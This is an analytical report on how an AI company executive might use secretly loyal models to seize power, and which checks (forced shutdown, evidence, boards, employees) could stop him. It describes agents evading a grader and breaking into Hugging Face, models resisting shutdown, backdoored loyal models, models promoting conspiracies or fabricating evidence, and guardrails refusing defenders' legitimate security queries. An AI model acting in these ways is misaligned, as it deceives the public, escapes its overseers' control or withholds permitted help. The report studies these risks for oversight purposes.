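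The most reliable repair is probably to return to weights saved before the tampering began. The logs might show when that was, but the company would lose a year of improvements. Any successor that the loyal model helped build would also be suspect. *AI Integrity* concedes that developers may never be certain that a model is clean, and suggests monitoring it in use and blocking harmful actions. This works much better for software than for political advice, because a second program can check code before anyone runs it, but nobody can say exactly what neutral advice on a tax bill would have been.

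*AI Integrity* also judged that the models of its day lacked the awareness and initiative to scheme on somebody's behalf unless a specific trigger prompted them. If so, a loyalty discovered soon would probably be the simpler kind, with a trigger that investigators could find and test. But that may not stay true for long. Perez recounts that in July some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up a message board and tried to evade the program grading them. The loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built had at most 32 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether audits of the largest models would do better or worse.

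### What stops working when the models do

About 700 of those agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team detected the intrusion with the help of AI tools and asked commercial AI models to analyse it. Bloch reports in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* that the models' safety guardrails blocked every query because they mistook a defender's questions for requests to help with hacking. The team switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* identifies this model as GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

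The commercial models refused by accident, but a company under investigation could deliberately make its models just as unhelpful, or quietly cut off the investigators' access. An open-weight model gives investigators some protection, because no supplier can withdraw a copy they already hold. The same copyability that makes a disloyal model impossible to recall let Hugging Face continue its investigation in July after the commercial models refused. The open-weight model still has to be capable enough for the work. Hugging Face's was, but the agents it was used to investigate were not trying to deceive investigators on anyone's behalf.

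Governments rely heavily on AI. *AI Integrity* cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, when it made up 95% of the federal total. These figures measure use, and they don't show how few companies supply the AI or whether an agency would fail without one particular model. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it argued that other public models had comparable abilities, which implies that most customers could have switched. Switching would be slower for an agency that had built years of procedures around one supplier, and impossible if every other supplier were much worse.

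Stopping a model also doesn't undo the work it has already done. *AI Integrity* imagines a popular coding agent that plants weaknesses in the software it writes. Its makers discover the problem nine months later, and everyone who used the agent must then treat every system updated in that time as compromised. The government and industry end up rewriting years of software because they can't tell the good code from the bad. The agencies in the newspaper case would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

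Some officials would conclude that a suspect model is safer than no model, particularly if it runs something urgent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends deciding in advance which functions must continue and what independent alternatives could take them over. A tested fallback lets an agency obey a shutdown order the same afternoon. Without one, the agency will ask for an exemption, which the executive will readily support.

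### Why force would probably work now

Despite these difficulties, a determined government could stop the executive of a present-day AI company. Police can find and arrest him and his engineers. He has no soldiers or armed robots to keep the police out of the buildings that house the chips his models run on. Other companies often own these buildings. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity from SpaceX, and no company can pay bills of that size in secret. If its bank froze its accounts, the company would soon have no staff, electricity or anywhere to run its models.

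He would also need many people to cooperate. Technicians replace broken hardware, utility workers keep the power on, and lawyers advise the cloud provider on whether it may keep serving a customer in contempt of court. Each has less to gain from the plot than the executive and could go to prison for helping. Once the government makes its position clear, suppliers no longer need to wait for one another to act.

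The limited record supports this. Anthropic gave in to a government demand within a day in June, and Perez cites a news report that it had been given only 90 minutes. OpenAI halted its most capable models in September and started training again on 1 October, according to The Insider, so a laboratory and its customers can survive a stop that lasts days. Both companies cooperated, so these cases don't show how an executive facing prison would behave. But a government that can send armed officers depends less on his cooperation than a regulator that can only impose fines.

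A shutdown wouldn't need to be perfect to stop the insiders. If officials seized the main data centres, arrested the team and warned customers, the executive would be left with perhaps a hidden copy of the AI, a few chips and no organisation. That could be a serious security problem for years, but it would be hard to run a country with so little.

Force could fail if several of these facts changed. A company might acquire its own power plants, stockpile chips and spread its data centres across countries that would not enforce one another's orders. It might replace its technicians with robots, so that nobody inside could refuse to keep the machines running. If it also had weapons, as in the Forethought scenario with the drones, officers could no longer simply walk in. If the police and army depended on its models, they might not be able to plan a raid without the company finding out. The first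 two changes alone would probably only make a shutdown slower and more expensive, but company weapons or army systems loyal to the company could prevent one.

The models might also resist. Perez cites experiments in which some advanced models interfered with their own shutdown in order to finish a task, and research explaining why almost any goal gives a system some reason to keep running. An executive could also train his models to protect his control. The July agents broke into other companies' computers, which is part of what they would need to do to move their own weights there and keep running for months. The September delay was caused by a broken mechanism and hesitant people, so it is almost no evidence of how long a model could resist shutdown if it tried.

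Outsiders could see most of these changes coming, because power plants need permits, robots need factories, and armies sign contracts with their suppliers. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice if researchers inside the company found a way to run its best model on a tenth of the chips. The same stolen hardware could then run ten times as many hidden copies, so a raid on the main data centres would achieve less.

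## Experiments on denial, disbelief and tolerance of wrongdoing

Officials are unlikely to raid a data centre because of logs they think are forged. In the newspaper case, the company can easily make them think so, because any good language model can write several hundred pages of plausible logs in an afternoon. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the liar's dividend, the benefit a guilty person gains by calling true evidence fake when fakes are common. They pointed out that deepfakes (realistic synthetic recordings), as well as deceiving people, make true evidence easier to deny, and more so as the public learns how good the fakes have become.

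### Politicians who call true stories fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about a politician who had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or called the story fake. In one version of the denial, the politician claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

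When the story came as text, the two denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively, which political psychologists would call a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed a politician who said nothing, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician called the story fake. Opposition fell slightly even among voters from the other party.

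Video was much harder to deny. Stressing uncertainty failed in both experiments that used video. Blaming opponents failed in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. That experiment came just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8%. If familiarity with deepfakes explains the change, video probably protects less against denial now. In any case, an AI company's logs are text, so leaked logs are the kind of evidence these denials worked against.

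The denials did not always work by changing what people believed. Three of the experiments found no clear effect on belief in the story, so some participants may have believed it and supported the politician anyway. The last experiment asked more precisely whether the politician had said the words, and belief fell from 44% without a denial to about 35% with one.

The dividend may be modest. Calling a story fake worked better than apologising, but not significantly better than a plain denial, which guilty people have always been able to make. *Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the research, reports that fact-checking eliminated the gains in another experiment. Participants also saw only one story and one reply, whereas a newspaper with several hundred pages of logs could keep publishing, and its two engineers could answer questions. People might demand more proof of an attempt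 to seize power than of a rude remark, or they might just pay closer attention.

### Voters who disapprove and vote the same way

Even people who believe an accusation may not act on it. *Democracy in America* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) reports an experiment from August and September 2018 in which 1,691 Americans chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed at random in party, policies and personal traits. Some also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor should ignore rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. In an earlier survey, the vast majority of the same respondents had correctly called such positions undemocratic.

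Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3%, but by only about 3.5 points when the candidates had the combinations of party and policy that usually appear in real elections. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate if both candidates respected democracy, and 54.8% did if their own party's candidate did not. So only about 13% of a party's voters (8.3 out of 63.1) deserted it. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely than undemocratic positions.

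Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare those votes with the ones cast on election day. Only politically moderate precincts turned against the candidate.

Later experiments on ballot fraud and gerrymandering again found that few voters cross party lines to punish cheating. They also found that people feel less attached to their own party after learning that it cheated, an effect that doesn't show up in vote counts. A loss of 3.5 points is also enough to decide a close election.

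Voters don't choose chief executives, so these percentages don't carry over to an AI company. However, an official who is sure that the executive corrupted the models would face a similar choice, because punishing him might mean giving up the best AI available. Graham and Svolik's respondents punished a candidate somewhat more when the opponent came from the same party, and punishing one didn't help the other party (13.3 points against 10.4). By analogy, exposure should work better when customers can switch to an equally good model or the board has a trusted deputy ready to take over.

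### How far a conversation moves opinion

A politician usually gives everyone the same denial, but an AI company could have its models argue with each doubter separately. Researchers have measured how persuasive such conversations are on ordinary political questions, but not on accusations against the company that made the model.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. A typical chat moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed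 at the start. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, but they also made more mistakes when they did this. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Still, the false claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more convincing. An executive might therefore persuade people just as well with many mostly true statements, which fact-checkers would find harder to attack.

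Models were also more persuasive than skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The experiments compared models with professional canvassers and with elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, so it probably came from the number of claims a model can make. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

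Five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about slow changes in public opinion, but an executive whose power grab is exposed may need people to hesitate for only a few weeks, until it can no longer be stopped. His models could also talk to the same people again.

Opinions about famous people seem harder to move. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Donald Trump, supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards him. Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a chatbot that favoured her. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Opinions about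 a well-known chief executive may be more like opinions about a presidential candidate than opinions about an obscure policy, and if so, these smaller figures are the better guide.

Participants in all these studies had agreed to take part, and most people would not spend ten minutes debating politics with an AI. But someone who asks an AI assistant whether the leaked logs are real has chosen to start the conversation.

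### AI that corrects false beliefs

AI can also help people reach the truth. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI model argue against it. In two experiments with 2,193 people, the model still reduced belief when the researchers told participants that it would try to change their minds, roughly halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the model not to use evidence or reasoning. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. That would help a newspaper that has a lot of evidence and can answer readers' particular doubts.

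However, an exposure would arrive as breaking news, before anyone had gathered all the evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump (472 people) and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Conversations with a model lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points out of 100, compared with conversations about something else. A plain list of the known facts lowered belief much less. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied more on advising caution and asking questions.

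That technique might work just as well against a true story. A report that a chief executive has secretly trained his models to serve him sounds like a conspiracy theory, and in the first few days a model could honestly say that the evidence was incomplete and people should wait for an official account. Many people might then doubt a real plot, even though nobody had told the model to lie. This is an inference, because the experiments were about theories that lacked good evidence.

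*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, so the truth had no clear advantage. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

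In these experiments, misled participants' belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started, after they learned in a second conversation which claims had been false. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers admitted that the model had misled people, which an accused company would not do.

Safeguards also made a large difference. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them stayed about as effective. Among four newer models, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted them as instructed. But the company that makes a model chooses its safeguards, so an executive who controls the company could remove them.

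### What an accused AI company could do

An AI company has ways to deny wrongdoing that an ordinary politician lacks. Researchers have tested some of them in other settings, but nobody has tested them together or in defence of a company accused of a power grab.

| Step | Closest test | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Call genuine logs fake | Schiff and colleagues found that this worked against text and mostly failed against video | That it would work for a company facing a much graver charge |
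| Tailor a denial to each doubter | Hackenburg and colleagues measured large shifts in opinion after conversations | That a model could persuade people about its own maker |
| Shape what assistants answer | Costello and colleagues found that most models would mislead people when told to | That a company could do this to millions of users without anyone noticing |
| Flood public discussion | Experiments on what individuals would post | That a flood of messages would change what most people believe |
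| Fabricate records | Experiments in which models invented claims during a chat | That forged records would survive expert examination |

Shaping assistants' answers may be the most powerful of these steps, because people who wanted to know the truth would ask the company's model. It could also work without false statements. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points, because the model selected true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the makers of persuasive AI could tilt public arguments by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

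People can protect themselves by asking a rival's assistant the same question. If the answers differed sharply, somebody would probably publish the comparison, just as users posted about Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions. Warnings might also help, though the evidence is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection, but in *Just the Facts* people changed their minds even when they knew the AI was trying to persuade them.

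A company could flood public discussion with its denial by using automated accounts or by persuading real people to spread it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post about a conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to share it. The share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after an AI model argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points after three of the four models tested argued for it. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories despite its instructions, and the share fell by 20.8 points. People seem reluctant to spread claims that might embarrass them. That reluctance might help a company deny a real plot, because the company would be arguing against a conspiracy theory. Nearly all the theories in the experiment were false, so its results can't show whether people prefer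 to share what is true or what sounds sensible.

The executive could fabricate innocent logs covering the same dates. He could also send the newspaper a few forged pages that made him look guilty, wait for it to print them, and then prove they were fake, so that readers would doubt the genuine pages too. Models will invent evidence. When promoting conspiracy theories with permission to do so, models other than GPT-5.2 made false claims between 41% and 89% of the time. But it is much harder to invent a year of records that agree with those held by customers, suppliers and former staff.

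### Public belief and official proof

These experiments measure ordinary people's opinions, but some remedies don't depend on public opinion. A judge can order the company to produce its original records and question its engineers under oath even if half the country thinks the logs are fake. In a US federal court, a party who wants a jury to see a document needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, so the executive can't keep the logs out just by pointing out that AI could have written them. That argument would help him more at a criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

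Someone accused of a power grab might also gain from claiming that the evidence is fabricated, even if nobody believes him. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper about the International Criminal Court, argues that such a claim can have procedural value without persuading the judges. For example, they may need to hear from experts before rejecting it, which takes time. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) compares such claims with an older defence, in which the accused says that somebody else put incriminating files on his computer. Investigators have developed ways to deal with that defence, but have done less work on claims that evidence is a deepfake.

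Even a convinced public may achieve nothing. Most of the voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment knew that the positions were undemocratic and could vote against them, but the public has no vote on who runs an AI company. Public opinion would matter mainly through its influence on directors, suppliers and officials, who may each wait to see what the others do. They have lawyers and technical staff to examine the evidence, so they may be harder to fool than survey participants. But they also have more to lose by acting, and public doubt would give them an excuse to wait.

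### What signatures, logs and copies can prove

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It shows that a file has not changed since somebody with the key signed it, but not who used the key or whether the contents are true. If the executive's team held the key, they could sign a forgery or claim that a thief had signed the real logs.

Digital signatures can make it easier to deny a genuine leak. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a reasonable person would assign to a genuine record being fake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 genuine company records and 10 forgeries are in circulation, all unsigned. The chance that any one record is a forgery is 10 in 110, or about 9%. If companies then sign 90 of the genuine records, the unsigned records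 are 10 genuine ones and 10 forgeries, so the chance that an unsigned record is a forgery rises to 50%. Secret plotters would prefer to leave their own records unsigned. A company could avoid this problem by having its systems automatically sign every record with a key that its executives can't access.

Logs are more trustworthy if outsiders can tell when someone has changed them. A program can compute a short fingerprint from any file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. If each log entry contains the fingerprint of the previous entry, nobody can rewrite an old entry undetected without also rewriting everything after it. The company could still rewrite the whole log undetected, unless an outsider already had one of the later fingerprints. A regulator who received a fingerprint each month could prove that a log had changed, but not that it was accurate in the first place,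 and the log would still omit unrecorded conversations.

Independent copies would help most, because the executive would have to corrupt several organisations to alter them all. The cloud company has its own records of when training runs took place, and the agencies have saved the models' advice. In the newspaper case, the best evidence may be the security holes in the agencies' software. If an engineer at the agency finds a hole exactly where the logs show one, the claim that the logs are a forgery becomes very hard to believe, because the forger would have had to discover or plant the hole.

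Proving that evidence is genuine can also endanger the person who leaked it. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that people rebutting a claim that evidence is fake may need to reveal private details, such as raw data or where they were at the time. An engineer who still works at the company could lose her anonymity that way.

Even a perfect signature on the logs would not refute the spokesman in the newspaper case, who said that the newspaper had misread a routine experiment, not that the logs were fake. Investigators would have to show that customers received the models from the supposed experiment. They might do this by comparing the fingerprints of the weights in the logs with those of the weights on the cloud company's servers. They would still need emails or witnesses to show that the executive had ordered it.

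## How boards and employees of AI companies have acted

Those witnesses would probably be the company's own employees, and its directors would be best placed to act on their evidence. At OpenAI, both groups had to take sides in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody had accused him of trying to seize power, but the episode is the clearest test of what happens when directors of a leading AI company use their powers against its chief executive.

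### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had strong formal power over the company. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and a majority of them could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. The six directors were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders had enough votes to remove Altman. According to a later investigation by The New Yorker, Sutskever and others had also compiled about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photographs, in which they alleged that Altman had misled managers and directors, particularly about safety.

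Around noon on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman on a video call. Half an hour later it announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It gave no examples and did not publish the 70 pages. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had almost no notice. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned the same day. The company told staff in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance".

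By Saturday investors were working to bring Altman back. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive two days earlier, wanted to rehire them both. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were leaving.

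On Monday Microsoft said that Altman and Brockman would join it to start a new research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. They would have left for Microsoft, as Gioino recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed the letter and publicly apologised for his role.

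The two sides agreed on terms late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. The investigators attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). In March 2024 they concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report. Employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to a Washington Post story cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

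The directors had acted within their powers in dismissing Altman, but that did little to help them. They had no successor ready, since Murati wanted Altman back and at least two other candidates reportedly turned the job down. No major investor supported them either. Because they kept their evidence private, employees knew only of a vague charge, which the company itself had played down. Employees had to weigh that charge against the risk that the dismissal would derail a planned share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion.

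An exposed power grab would differ on that last point, because the newspaper would have published the reasons before the board met. The 2023 dismissal happened without an exposure, so we can't tell from it whether people who had read the 70 pages would still have signed the letter.

The employees, who had no vote, got the decision reversed within two days of publishing their letter. Microsoft made this much easier because, the signers wrote, it had assured them of jobs, so nobody risked unemployment. Employees reluctant to sign alone could also wait and watch the number of signatures rise. If a rival laboratory made the same offer on the day the newspaper published its logs, the accused company's staff might force out a guilty executive just as quickly.

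But the 745 signatures may not all reflect considered opinions. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Transformer names four employees worried about safety who appear not to have signed, although one of them, Jan Leike, called on the board to resign.

The law professor Jesse Fried, who wrote a paper on such arrangements with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". They had thought Altman could not be trusted to run OpenAI safely, but he remained there after they had left. Fried and Reiter compare them with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the ice-cream maker's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop the sale of Ben & Jerry's by its Israeli licensee. The next year Unilever gave the licensee a permanent right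 to sell there. In both cases reasonable people could dispute the directors' judgment, and the people with the money did. Investors would find it harder to defend an executive whose own logs showed him taking control of government software, and some might fear prosecution if they tried.

### Who could dismiss the chief executive now

OpenAI has since changed its structure, under conditions it negotiated with two state attorneys general, and the nonprofit that chooses the company's directors is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The company's board could vote to dismiss a chief executive, and if it refused, the Foundation could replace the board. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so if the board had decided to protect the chief executive, the Foundation would be unlikely to replace it. Fried says that Altman himself selected the company's current board.

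Two members of the Foundation's board are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on that board. Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. They could not outvote the other members, but either could show them the logs. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the new arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that for people who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

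Anthropic, which became a public company on 19 November 2026, divides control among three groups. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, fills four of the seven board seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Other employees get a third class of share, with votes on a few limited matters.

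The Trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive over the objections of the other three, but only if all four agreed, so a vacancy could leave them without a majority. In October 2026 one of the four seats was empty, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), notes that the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split three to three over dismissing him, he might have claimed the deciding vote, and the directors who wanted him dismissed would have had to ask a court to stop him.

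It is less clear whether the Trust could make a dismissal last. In June, Fried understood that a large enough investor majority could abolish the Trust, and he thought this would keep the trustees from going too far. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, a chief executive who kept both groups' loyalty could survive the trustees' opposition, much as Altman survived his board's. The founders would need the employees, though, which would give Anthropic's staff a formal role that OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023.

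The founders might not agree with one another, either. Any four of the seven decide how their share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, hold two of the seven places and would need two more. If no majority forms, the founders' share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If exposing a power grab split the founders, ordinary investors could therefore gain a say that they normally lack. A columnist in NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* doubts that they would split, since they share a strong sense of mission and are each worth about $20 billion.

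At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg, a reporter for The Information. The directors could dismiss him, but he could use his votes to replace them. Alphabet's chief executive could remove the head of Google DeepMind, which is a unit of Alphabet, so a plot confined to DeepMind would be fairly easy to end. If the plot reached the top of Alphabet, the decision would fall to its board and ultimately to its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold a majority of the votes. At SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, no one can remove Elon Musk without his consent.

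| Company | Who could dismiss the chief executive | Who could prevent or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, or the Foundation by replacing that board | Nobody formally, but staff and investors managed it in 2023 |
| Anthropic | The board, where the Trust's directors have four of seven seats | Founders and employees together, if they can overrule the Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive | Alphabet's board and its two founders |
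| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg, by replacing the directors |
| SpaceXAI | Musk | Musk |

### What employees did when something came out

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, said he gave up equity to stay free to speak. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and critics accused him of lying. Within about a week, after an outcry from current and former staff, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's earned shares and began releasing former employees from the agreements.

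Here, exposure both stopped and reversed the conduct without a regulator or a lawsuit. But OpenAI had little to lose by backing down. It said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it had good reason to reassure the people it wanted to hire. An executive plotting to seize power would defeat his whole purpose by handing over control of his models.

Many of the people most likely to object were leaving by then. Transformer counted eight employees known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. When Leike resigned, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A resignation like his draws attention to a problem, but it also removes someone who would recognise a suspicious training run or refuse to help with it.

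Two years later, employees were organising across companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support ways to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, later put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading laboratories, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That is a much smaller share than the 97% who signed at OpenAI in 2023. The signers were also asking for something harder, a new government policy rather than a change of mind by four directors. In September Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. The letter may have contributed to this, as may the summer's accidents, but nobody can separate their effects.

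Some employees have done more than sign letters. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Another researcher, Marks, said that more senior employees are more worried. He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Fortune, 2026).

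Given Marks's explanation, I doubt we can simply infer that people who will help to build something they think might kill everyone would also put up with a power grab.

An employee can tell herself that a rival would build a dangerous model if her company stopped. That reasoning doesn't apply to her chief executive's plan to control the government, because removing him would not hand the plan to a competitor.

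In the last week of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, according to Reuters. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also slowed the release of an earlier Astra model in August because of cybersecurity risks. Employees' test results can therefore lead a major AI company to give up revenue while its rivals keep selling. But in this case the company's leaders accepted the results, and under OpenAI's own framework the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI was also testing for faults in a model, and a secretly loyal model might have passed.

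Within days, newspapers reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI had let METR's team work in its offices for six days. METR published a detailed report in late August.

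The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but it did not publicly describe the rest.

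Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property. On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, saying the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

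Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the evidence that OpenAI says it has. Any company needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but a guilty executive could use the same rule against an employee who was close to discovering him. An insider can also lose access quickly. By Korbak's account, a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, after which he could not have looked up a log or copied a file. Mowshowitz noted that most outside commentators believed the researchers, while people still at OpenAI did not comment. In 2023, by contrast, nearly the whole staff took a public position within three days.

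Fear did not stop more than two dozen people from describing the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to a reporter in November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models, and that some feared executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

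One idea under discussion was to keep future models for internal use only. This might protect the public from a dangerous model, but it would also give the company exclusive access to its best models, with the full support of the people most worried about safety. Fewer outsiders would know what those models could do, so the remaining employees would be almost the only people able to notice if an executive misused the models.

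### Where employees' leverage comes from

The threat in the 2023 letter worked because OpenAI had little value without its staff. If all the signers had left, the company would have kept its computers and contracts but only 25 people. Researchers with the same skills were scarce, and another employer was ready to hire all the signers. A similar threat would be harder to organise today because OpenAI has about 4,500 employees. A letter signed by the same share of staff would need about 4,350 signatures, many from people who have never met.

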